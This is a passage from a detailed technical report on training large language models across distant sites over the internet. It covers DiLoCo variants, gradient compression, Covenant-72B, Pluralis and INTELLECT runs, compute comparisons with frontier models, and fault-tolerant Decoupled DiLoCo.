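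A later test suggests that the changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the overlap alone, without fragments or 4-bit numbers. The researchers had checked the details with the inventors of Streaming DiLoCo. With an H of 100 and a five-step delay, training diverged after about 900 steps, meaning the loss shot up and did not recover. With the H of 30 and the outer step size from the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, it diverged after about 500 steps. Apparently a model tolerates a slightly outdated fragment much better than a full set of outdated parameters.

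The overlap also saved almost no time on the slow links in that test, because each exchange took as long as dozens of computing steps and only five steps could run while data was being sent.

### Sending fewer bits

Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit numbers are produced by *quantization*, which means storing each number less precisely. One bit gives the sign and three give the rough size as a power of two. The replicas convert the numbers they receive back to 32 bits before adding them, so that rounding errors don't accumulate. Douillard and colleagues saw no loss of quality in models of up to four billion parameters.

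Cutting each entry from 32 bits to 4 makes the message eight times smaller. To shrink it much further, a replica has to leave out most of the entries. In *top-k sparsification*, it sends only the k largest entries and their positions, and the others count as zero. On its own, this loses a lot of information. For example, if a parameter needs a small change in the same direction every round, its entry might never be large enough to send.

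*Error feedback* deals with this by carrying the omitted remainder forward. Each replica keeps a buffer, e, with one entry per parameter. In every round it does the following:

1. It shrinks the old buffer slightly and adds the new difference: e ← β × e + Δᵢ.
2. It picks the largest entries of e, rounds them and sends them.
3. It subtracts what it has sent from e and keeps the rest for the next round.

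Suppose a parameter's difference is 0.3 in every round, β is 0.95 and an entry has to reach 1.0 to be among the largest. The buffer grows from 0.3 to 0.585, then to 0.856 and then to 1.11, so the replica sends the entry in the fourth round. The differences over those four rounds add up to 1.2, so most of the change is sent, though late.

SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, combines error feedback with DiLoCo's long stretches of solitary training. They compared it with other methods on a model with 512 million parameters, eight replicas and ten billion tokens:

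| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo (H = 15, 8-bit) | 163 | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo (H = 15), 3.1% of entries | 163 | 17 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo (H = 15), 0.8% of entries | 163 | 5 MB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo came within 0.01 of ordinary training when it sent only 3.1 percent of the entries, and each replica sent almost 900 times less data in total. It also beat DiLoCo, even though DiLoCo sent every entry.

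In the earlier Streaming DiLoCo experiments, dropping entries hurt the model much more than using 4-bit numbers did. Sarfi and colleagues also got poor results when they added top-k to DiLoCo, even with error feedback. The combination worked once they also removed the outer optimizer's momentum.

Their explanation is that the buffer already does the job of momentum, since both are fading totals of past differences. They tested this by giving each replica its own momentum and deleting the largest entries after every exchange, much as error feedback does. The loss was 2.761, almost identical to DiLoCo's 2.760.

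The July 2026 version of the paper reports the same advantage over DiLoCo for models with up to two billion parameters and for larger numbers of replicas. Sarfi and Lidin both work for Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, so an independent replication would be useful.

Covenant-72B uses SparseLoCo with more aggressive settings. The software divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends the 64 largest from each. Every one of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

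- compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- full block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

The full block is 146 times as large as the compressed message, which matches the compression that Lidin and colleagues report. They don't give the precision of the uncompressed numbers, but the ratio is 146 only if each has 32 bits. With 16-bit numbers, it would be 73. Positions take up most of the compressed message. A perfect code would need about 7.4 bits for each position instead of 12, but computing it took too long to be worthwhile.

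In the example, compression cuts the time to send an outer gradient from almost six and a half hours to just over two and a half minutes. Over the whole run, it cuts sending time from four years to ten days.

Receiving messages is harder than sending them. The ring that large sites can use works poorly with sparse messages, because each replica selects different entries and adding the messages together produces many more nonzero entries. Instead, each replica downloads every other replica's message and adds them up. With 20 replicas and a 100-megabit line, the download takes 50 minutes per round. With about 290 replicas, each would download as much as in an uncompressed ring.

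Lidin and colleagues put the average exchange at 70 seconds, which would keep the chips busy 94.5 percent of the time, a much better figure. They assume connections of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down, but at those speeds the upload alone should take 143 seconds and the downloads about ten minutes. Either the participants had faster connections or they exchanged less data than the compression scheme implies. If both speed limits had applied, the chips would have been busy about two thirds of the time, which is still workable.

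### Splitting the model across nodes

In all of these methods, every replica holds the entire model. Training also needs memory for the optimizer's records, so a 72-billion-parameter model takes 864 gigabytes at 32 bits. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds two thirds more, although software can move much of that to cheaper memory when the chips don't need it. Lidin and colleagues required each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which excludes almost everyone with a gaming computer.

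*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that a project for people without access to large clusters has to split the model across machines. Very large models usually use fully sharded data parallelism, which divides even individual layers among chips and so, like tensor parallelism, needs very fast links. Pipeline parallelism is much easier over the internet because each machine communicates only with its neighbors in the chain.

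*SWARM Parallelism* (2023) presents a pipeline method for training on unreliable, poorly connected machines. According to the paper, the method suits large models because computation grows faster than communication as layers widen (the *square-cube law*). Doubling a layer's width doubles the amount of data it passes to the next machine for each token but quadruples the computation, because its matrices have twice as many rows and twice as many columns. On the same chip, the link then has four times as long to carry twice as much data, so it needs half the bandwidth.

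According to *SWARM Parallelism*, some of the larger models could already train at full efficiency on a few hundred megabits per second. Splitting individual layers across machines also gets easier as the layers get wider, but at 500 megabits per second it would become practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, compared with 8,192 in Covenant-72B.

Streaming DiLoCo also needs less bandwidth as models grow, because each training step takes longer and leaves more time to send each fragment. In the simulations, the required bandwidth fell from 2.0 gigabits per second for a model with one billion parameters to 1.1 for one with 100 billion.

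This advantage shrinks if the developer adds chips along with parameters, as developers normally do to finish on time. Epoch AI gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose nodes trained alone for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for about 7. If the nodes could train during the exchange, Epoch AI's formula implies that the model could be only about 2.7 times as large before the exchange took as long as the training. The limit is lower than the fivefold increase the original times suggest because the larger model takes longer to send and the additional chips also shorten the 38 minutes.

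A pipeline's traffic also grows with the amount of training data, unlike DiLoCo's. At 16 bits per number, a machine in the middle of a 72-billion-parameter pipeline would upload about 260,000 bits for every token, half of it results for the next machine and half gradients for the previous one. A 100-megabit line could keep up with around 380 tokens per second. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens would take 91 years. Many pipelines could split the data, but as replicas they would also have to synchronize.

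So pipelines over the internet need compression too, and it's harder to do. An error in a compressed gradient affects one update, whereas an error in a layer's output passes through every later layer and grows. The startup Pluralis Research has a method, first called Protocol Models, that restricts each layer's output to a small set of directions, so that a short list of numbers can describe it. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this removes up to 99 percent of the traffic in both directions without slowing the model's progress per step. A 99 percent cut would reduce the 91 years to about 11 months.

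Researchers have trained models with billions of parameters on cheap GPUs over links as slow as 80 megabits per second, and the models learned as well as they did on a 100-gigabit-per-second network. *ResBM* (2026), a newer pipeline design, is being added to IOTA, a network intended for participants who have no reason to trust each other.

### The price in compute

Replicas that train alone drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of their work. Charles and colleagues measured this waste by training models of seven sizes, between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas and an H of 30. They set the amount of data by model size alone and tuned the main settings for every combination. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters on up to four replicas, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

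The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty is smaller for larger models, and with two replicas the largest ones even do better than ordinary training. But they also do better with a single DiLoCo replica, which saves no communication and gains only from the outer optimizer. The owner of a giant campus could use that optimizer too, so it is fairer to compare eight replicas with one. For the model with 2.4 billion parameters, this raises the penalty from 1.1 to 1.5 percent.

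A percent or two sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Charles and colleagues fit their results with

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Since they use 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of N. To make up for M replicas, a developer therefore needs about M^0.24 times as much compute, or 1.6 times as much for eight replicas. Epoch AI reads the same paper as implying 1.5 times for eight and, "naively", 6 times for 10,000. The formula above gives nearly 9 times for 10,000.

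The penalty has been measured only for up to eight replicas. Going from there to 10,000 means extrapolating the curve by a factor of more than a thousand, and even short extrapolations from these data can fail. Charles and colleagues also fit a separate curve for each number of replicas. For two replicas, the curve crosses that of ordinary training at two or three billion parameters, and the larger runs confirmed this. For four replicas, the curves cross at around four billion, so DiLoCo should have been ahead at ten billion, but it was still 0.3 percent behind.

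Of the other formulas tested, the one that best predicted the held-back results has the number of replicas in the exponent of N, so it would give meaningless results for 10,000 replicas.

The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 64 replicas, but only with the 150-million-parameter model. Each additional replica brought its own compute and data. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight, but only to 14.96 with 64, which used eight times as much compute as eight replicas. Part of the reason is that very large batches help little under any method, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of replicas drifting apart. It does suggest that adding replicas to a small model soon yields little improvement.

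A larger H also reduces model quality. In the 2023 experiments, synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments with one billion parameters, going from 30 steps to 100 raised the loss from 2.48 to 2.50 with two replicas and from 2.50 to 2.53 with four. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long intervals better. The exception was an H of 1, which gave the worst results of all. Douillard and colleagues suggest that outer gradients are small and noisy when the replicas have taken so few steps.

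Results for SparseLoCo suggest that these estimates may be too pessimistic. Applying the same conversion from loss to compute to the comparison by Sarfi and colleagues, DiLoCo needs about 1.7 times as much compute as ordinary training, while SparseLoCo needs about 8 percent more than ordinary training. Because the published losses are rounded, the SparseLoCo figure could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 percent, and the test used only eight replicas of a small model.

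Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows only with about the cube root of the number of replicas, so each replica's share of the batch shrinks as replicas are added. If 10,000 replicas divided a batch of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek v3's developers used, each would get about 6,300 tokens per step, or three passages of the length used for Covenant-72B. Each replica would finish its inner steps quickly and then spend most of its time communicating.

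A project can have fewer replicas than participants, however. At eight B200 GPUs each, 10,000 replicas of a 72-billion-parameter model would take 80,000 GPUs, far more than a project needs to involve 10,000 people. If those people each contributed a home computer, and pipelines combined every hundred computers into one replica, the project would have only 100 replicas to synchronize. The formula from Charles and colleagues, again extrapolated, gives a penalty of about three times the compute for 100 replicas, not counting losses from the pipelines.

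## What has been trained across distant sites

Several groups have trained sizable models over the internet, so the methods can be judged by real runs as well as simulations. The table lists the main pretraining runs. Most of the compute figures are based on the standard estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to compute the gradient.

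| Run | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP | Participants | Link speed | Quality against a centrally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 at a time, approved in advance | about 300 Mb/s (estimate) | 57.7, against 61.3 for Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved in advance | ordinary internet | 49.0, against 61.3 for Llama 2 7B |
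| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 70 in all, up to 20 at a time, open to anyone | up to 110 Mb/s up, 500 down | 69.6, against 69.3 for K2 (5.5 × 10²³ FLOP) |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines plus the company's own, open to anyone | hundreds of Mb/s | loss close to that of a central run |

The scores are averages over seven multiple-choice tests that Lidin and colleagues gave to all the models except Pluralis-8B. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360. The link speed for INTELLECT-1 assumes that its 14 machines exchanged 8-bit numbers in a ring, which took 8.3 minutes.

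INTELLECT-1 was at most two points behind Llama 2 7B on four of the tests, but nine points behind on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. Llama 2 7B was trained with 40 percent more compute. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time.

Consilience did much worse, scoring 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. This is weak evidence about training over the internet, because part of Consilience's training data was computer code and non-English text, which these tests don't measure, and the version tested came from the first run of an unfinished project.

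Training the same model both centrally and across distant sites is more informative. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Pluralis-8B ended within a small margin of a centrally trained reference model. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that a model trained on 24 internet-connected nodes beat a conventionally trained version on a set of tests. There is no obvious reason a slow network would improve a model, so the difference may be normal variation between runs. Both comparisons come from companies that promote distributed training.

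Pluralis-8B had the most participants of the four, but they contributed very little of the compute. The whole network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 per second for each trillion operations per second of rated speed, so its combined rated speed was about that of 40 H100s. In a dashboard snapshot from Pluralis during the run, the company's own machines supplied 92 percent of the computing power and contributors supplied 8 percent, about as much as two H100s. The run is good evidence that gaming computers can take part in pretraining, but weak evidence that volunteers could sustain a run by themselves.

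Pluralis says an earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run involved more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. That model was trained on only 36.6 billion tokens, so the run used about a sixteenth as much compute as Pluralis-8B.

0G Labs (2026) says that in July 2025 it trained a model with 107 billion parameters, more than any model in the table. It says it did so over connections of one gigabit per second, using technology developed with China Mobile. The number of parameters doesn't show how long the company trained the model. 0G Labs also said that it had started training the model again in public and would release the weights and benchmark results when it finished.

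Since Covenant-72B, Pluralis has trained a model with 13 billion parameters. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* dates the run to September 2026 and calls it a systems test. The run used 62.4 billion tokens and about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence so far that people who don't know or trust one another can train a large model together. The run was organized through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own currency, TAO. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave at any time.

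At least 70 registered identities contributed. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum, because identities can change hands. But one person may have registered several, so there could have been fewer than 70 separate owners.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections. That is doubtful for most of them, because the required eight B200 GPUs draw around 8 kilowatts before cooling, and servers of this kind normally stand in data centers. Covenant-72B probably ran in several commercial server rooms, on machines that different people owned or rented.

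An open network has to protect itself from participants who are careless, lazy or malicious. In each round, a program called a validator decided whose work counted:

1. It checked whether each participant was online and had the current version of the model.
2. For some participants, it measured the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying their update.
3. It repeated the measurement on the data assigned to that participant and on other data. An update that helped more on the other data earned a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work.
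4. It combined these results with the participant's past record and selected at most 20 updates.

The software then scaled the selected updates so that no single one could dominate the average. The participants didn't need direct connections to one another, because they uploaded their updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and downloaded everyone else's from there. The owners were scattered, but the run still relied on a validator and on Cloudflare's storage.

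Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time computing, compared with about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1. The Covenant-72B figure doesn't account for work that the validator rejected. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but updates from only 16.9 were used. If the others also trained honestly for the full 20 minutes of each round, only about 65 percent of the total machine time went into the model. A company with its own cluster avoids this loss because it doesn't need spare machines in case strangers leave or cheat.

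The developers also couldn't be sure how many people would take part, and they had planned the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) for more participants than joined. With fewer participants, the model needed more steps to get through its data, so the developers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, about a week of training.

Meta's Llama 2 70B has almost the same number of parameters as Covenant-72B, but Meta trained it on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 70B averages 71.3 on the seven tests, and Covenant-72B averages 69.6. Covenant-72B is slightly ahead on MMLU (67.1 to 65.6) and on one set of easy science questions, but behind on the other five tests by half a point to five and a half points.

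The chat versions differ more. Covenant's chat model scores 26.3 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama's, and follows instructions much better. Llama's is 8 and 9 points ahead on two tests of multi-step reasoning.

The comparison with Llama 2 70B can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the two models were also trained on different data. Covenant-72B appears to have done well for a run that used 57 percent of Llama 2 70B's compute, but Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training data. Covenant-72B was trained on a newer collection of web text, then on a selection rich in instructions, code and mathematics. A centralized run in 2026 could have used the same data. K2 is closer in compute, but that comparison has the same problem. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that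 none of these comparisons is fully controlled.

The Covenant-72B run was also small compared with centralized training runs. The Swiss Apertus model, which isn't a frontier model either, took 14 times as much compute. Microsoft's Atlanta campus could do all the arithmetic for Covenant-72B in under half an hour, at the speed Epoch AI assumes for the site.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

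In pretraining, every replica has to incorporate updates from the others. In reinforcement learning, most of the machines only download the current parameters and produce answers. A much smaller group compares the scores of answers to the same problem, updates the model and publishes the new parameters.

The generating machines never exchange anything with one another. They send back text, and at four bytes per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens is only 40 kilobytes, which a median home connection can upload in about 6 milliseconds. Downloading the parameters takes much longer. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 80 minutes to download at the median home speed. Most of the data therefore travels toward the participants, which suits home connections because they download faster than they upload.

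Those 80 minutes would still be a serious problem if all the machines had to wait for each new version, but *asynchronous* reinforcement learning lets the ones generating answers keep using an older version while the next one arrives. According to Epoch AI, the model generating answers is often two to five updates behind. If a lag of five updates is acceptable, the 80-minute download causes no waiting as long as each update takes at least 16 minutes. The drawback is that the training machines have to run every answer through the current model again before they can learn from it.

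Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was the largest run of this kind that Epoch AI knew of in December 2025. More than 800 nodes helped further train QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating answers took about four times as much compute as updating the model, so roughly four fifths of the computing could be done at scattered sites.

Part of that ratio comes from answers that Prime Intellect's software deliberately discards. If all the answers to a problem get the same score, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, so the software drops the whole group. The scattered machines then have to produce more answers, but the training machines have less to process. That makes sense if scattered machines are cheap and well-connected ones are scarce.

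Reinforcement learning still leaves some central dependencies. The remaining fifth of the compute calculated the gradients, and every participant depended on those machines for new parameters. The project also needed a capable pretrained model to start from. INTELLECT-2 shows that a network can improve a published model, which is much easier than creating one from scratch.

A home computer may also have too little memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes, more than a gaming GPU holds. In SYNTHETIC-2, a separate project to produce training data, Prime Intellect dealt with this by splitting the model into a pipeline across several machines.

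Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster. Epoch AI thinks the success of that run is a step toward larger decentralized ones, since it used the same asynchronous method. The run also shows that a company committed to decentralized training can still prefer one cluster for a bigger run.

Large companies can divide the work in the same way across their own sites, as in the 2026 *TensorHub* experiments with two data centers. A *Transformer* article suggests that a shift toward reinforcement learning might remove the need for huge facilities and special fiber links, which currently make large training projects easy to spot. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned in the article that researchers didn't yet understand reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

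### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished training three months later, still used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably wider.

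Epoch AI also estimated the computing speed of Covenant AI's network, which was then training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is about 300 times slower than its estimate of 3 × 10²⁰ for Microsoft's Atlanta campus.

The details of the run point to a much slower network. An average of 16.9 participants processed about 200 million tokens in each round of a little over 21 minutes:

200 million tokens × 72 billion parameters × 6 ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

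By this calculation, the campus was more than 4,000 times as fast. Epoch AI's figure is close to the combined rated 8-bit speed of all the chips submitting work, counting eight per participant. If Epoch AI calculated it that way, it compared the network's theoretical maximum speed with a realistic speed for the campus.

At the rate that Covenant-72B's participants achieved, matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 14,000 participants with eight B200s each, and more once the overhead of synchronizing so many replicas is included. Enough hardware exists, since those chips would be less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2026, but their owners would have to choose this project over every other use of the chips, including renting them out.

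The networks have grown quickly from a tiny base. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs over the internet grew 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would match frontier runs in size after about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

More recent runs don't support the faster trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about 15 months later, or roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, the networks would keep pace with the frontier but not catch up. This trend rests on only two runs, and one large project could change it. Still, growing 20-fold is much easier for a project that starts with a handful of GPUs than for one that already needs hundreds of expensive ones.

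The projection also depends on an enormous amount of hardware. If the compute used in frontier runs kept growing fivefold each year, a run in mid-2031 would use more than 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. To judge how much compute a network with many owners could gather, Epoch AI looks at two earlier projects that attracted large numbers of machines.

#### Folding@home

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates the movements of proteins for medical research. Epoch AI gives its peak speed as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4, and about 40 times as much as was used for Covenant-72B.

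*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts the peak at only 1.2 × 10¹⁸, in March 2020, and the normal level much lower. Protein simulation is also easier to share out than pretraining, because Folding@home can give each volunteer a separate piece of work, while machines in a pretraining run have to keep exchanging updates. The 2 × 10²⁵ figure should therefore count as an optimistic estimate of what unpaid volunteers could do.

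#### Bitcoin

Long, who founded Pluralis, agrees that volunteers alone are too few, but he argues that payment changes this, citing Bitcoin. Its miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, which he says was a hundred times more than the largest pools of compute that one company controlled at the time. He concludes that a network that paid its participants could assemble more computing power than any company and might therefore train the best models.

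Electricity is a poor basis for this comparison because mining machines cost much less per megawatt than AI chips. The cost estimate that Epoch AI uses implies about $2 million per megawatt for mining equipment and buildings, while Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt. To draw as much power with AI hardware, participants would have to invest almost twenty times as much as Bitcoin miners have.

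Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining infrastructure at about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI site of around one gigawatt and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By June 2026, the owner of Colossus 2 had spent more than $30 billion on a single campus.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. But at 20 times a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years. By then, frontier runs would have grown nearly a hundredfold and would still be about 16 times larger than internet runs. Without a new source of growth, a network the size of Bitcoin's would then fall further behind.

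### Optimists and sceptics

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that developers using this approach are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. Erdil had earlier told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

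Covenant-72B is further evidence that training across distant sites is feasible. Epoch AI had calculated that better compression could allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 over similar connections, and Covenant-72B is seven times its size. But it used only eight times the compute, because both models trained on about a trillion tokens. At least for models of this size, finding and paying for enough chips now looks like a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

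Many developers and their supporters remain confident. In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Jake Brukhman writes that every major objection has fallen, including those about cost and scalability. His main examples are the Covenant and Pluralis runs. He says the Pluralis run used thousands of GPUs, but Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes, and the dashboard snapshot shows that the company itself supplied most of the compute. Both runs are so far below the frontier that they provide little evidence about scalability.

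He also argues that a network can use devices that people have already paid for. That helps with cost, but gaming computers supplied only a small part of the Pluralis run's capacity, and Covenant-72B didn't use them.

Paying participants has its own risks. According to BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, Covenant AI's founder left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after the model's release. He sold about $10 million of TAO and accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling the network. TAO's price fell by at least a fifth within hours, which reduced the value of the reward for contributing chips. Other participants restarted the training network from its published code, so the project survived the loss of its main developers.

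They then announced a trillion-parameter model for May. At the speed of the Covenant-72B run, training it on the same amount of text would take more than three years, and training it on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take well over fifty. The time would be much shorter if the model used only a small part of its parameters for each token, or if many more participants joined. It is unclear whether the trillion-parameter run took place.

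Epoch AI's forecast still seems right, though its compute estimate may be somewhat high. If it proves wrong, the most likely reason is reinforcement learning. If generating answers came to take up most of the compute used to train frontier models, that work could move to scattered machines even if the problems of internet pretraining remained unsolved.

Even if the gap in compute stays this large, distributed networks can still produce useful models, because better data and algorithms let everyone do more with the same chips. Two years and eight months after Meta released Llama 2 70B, Covenant-72B came close to matching it with a little over half the compute.

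## What a training run loses when a site is lost

Spreading a training run across ten distant sites does not by itself let the run survive the loss of one. Under ordinary data parallelism, if one site stops responding, the other nine finish their own shares of the batch within seconds and then wait for a gradient that never arrives. Distance protects their chips from a fire or missile at the lost site, but the chips still sit idle.

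The owner's next step depends on how the sites divided the work. With data parallelism, engineers can restart the run with the nine remaining replicas. With pipeline parallelism, they first have to load the missing layers onto other chips. DiLoCo only postpones the wait for the missing replica's contribution, by at most 100 steps if the replicas exchange updates every 100 steps.

### What a checkpoint saves

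To avoid restarting from the beginning, engineers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of everything they need to continue the run: the parameters, the optimizer's records and the position in the training data. With the AdamW optimizer, a checkpoint holds about three numbers per parameter. If each number takes 32 bits, the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is about 12 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Sending it to another site takes 16 minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

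If a cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure wipes out half an hour of work on average, plus the time it takes to restart. The same is true of a bombed campus if a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere. Suppose a strike destroys a campus on day 60 of a 100-day run. The owner keeps nearly all of the 60 days' progress but has to find somewhere to do the remaining 40 days' work. Rented chips with half the campus's speed would take 80 days to do it.

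A checkpoint saves the training already done, but finishing the run still requires computing capacity. For a company like SpaceXAI, which had most of its compute in Memphis at the end of 2025, that capacity would be much harder to replace than the model.

Chips also break down without any help from an enemy, and in very large clusters they do so constantly. The average time between failures in a cluster is

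time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds, so returning to the last checkpoint each time is impractical. *Elastic* data parallelism drops the group of chips that includes the broken one, continues with the rest, and adds the group back after a repair. But all the other chips have to stop while the software rearranges the work, and at that failure rate, stops of tens of seconds use up much of the run.

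### How Decoupled DiLoCo keeps going

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo, developed at Google, in which no replica waits for another. Each replica is a separate cluster that uses ordinary data parallelism internally. The replicas exchange updates only through a central program, the *synchronizer*, which runs on ordinary processors without AI chips.

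As in Streaming DiLoCo, the replicas synchronize one fragment of the model at a time, here one of 24 at every step. An exchange goes like this:

1. Each replica trains on its own share of the data. After every step it sends the synchronizer a short status message, with the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since each fragment's last update.
2. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of replicas, the *quorum*, has reported. In most of the tests, the quorum was one.
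3. It waits a little longer, for a *grace window*, so that slightly slower replicas can take part.
4. It fetches the fragment from every replica that has reported and combines their changes, giving more weight to those that did more work. Missing replicas get a weight of zero.
5. It applies the outer optimizer and sends out the new version of the fragment. The replicas keep training in the meantime and overwrite their own version when the new one arrives.

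The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. Each exchange can take as long as two training steps without holding anyone up, so

spare time = 2 × length of a step − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

If each step takes five seconds, reaching the quorum takes one second and synchronizing takes four, then five seconds are left over, and the window can use part of that time.

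In one test, eight replicas trained a two-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight replicas, goodput (the share of available machine time spent on useful training) was 84 percent. When it waited for only one, goodput rose to 100 percent, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Most updates then used a single replica's work. Adding a grace window, a short wait for more replicas to report, brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

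The weight of each replica is

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Suppose a healthy replica takes 24 steps of one million tokens each. Its weight is the number of tokens it processes times the number of tokens per step, both in millions, or 24 × 1 = 24. A slower replica that takes only 12 such steps gets a weight of 12. A replica that has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens also processes 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6. The formula gives more weight to large batches, whose gradients are more exact.

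After a short stall, a replica resumes training with slightly outdated parameters and receives a new version of every fragment within 24 steps. After a longer absence, it needs a full copy of the current state. It connects to the synchronizer, waits for the next update and then requests the parameters and optimizer records from a healthy replica, which continues training while it sends them. The returning replica stores any updates that arrive during the transfer, applies them when the transfer finishes and rejoins the run. New replicas join in the same way.

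The system allows 24 steps for this transfer before the others have to wait. With five-second steps, that is two minutes, and sending the 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model in that time would require a link of 800 gigabits per second. A 5-gigabit line would take more than five hours. A pause that long would be ruinous after every chip failure, but an owner could easily accept one when a bombed site comes back after months of repairs.

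Checkpoints remain the last resort if too much fails at once. Saving them takes some coordination because the replicas are at different steps at any moment. The synchronizer saves its own state at a set step, and its next message prompts each replica to save its own. A replica that is down is left out and can later get its state from a healthy one.

### What the tests found

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures among a million chips. Each chip failed at random about once a year, and each failure took a whole group of chips out of service until the failed chip was repaired or replaced. The table gives the resulting goodput. The last column is the share of time when at least one replica was training.

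| Replicas | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips | Goodput, 2.4 million chips | Some training under way, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% | 59% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% | 100% |

A run that would take 100 days on chips that never fail would take about 114 days with eight replicas (88 percent of the ideal speed) and 172 days with one elastic cluster of 1.2 million chips (58 percent). *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares the 88 percent with 27 percent for data parallelism. The 58 percent is a fairer comparison, because the 27 percent is for data parallelism without elasticity.

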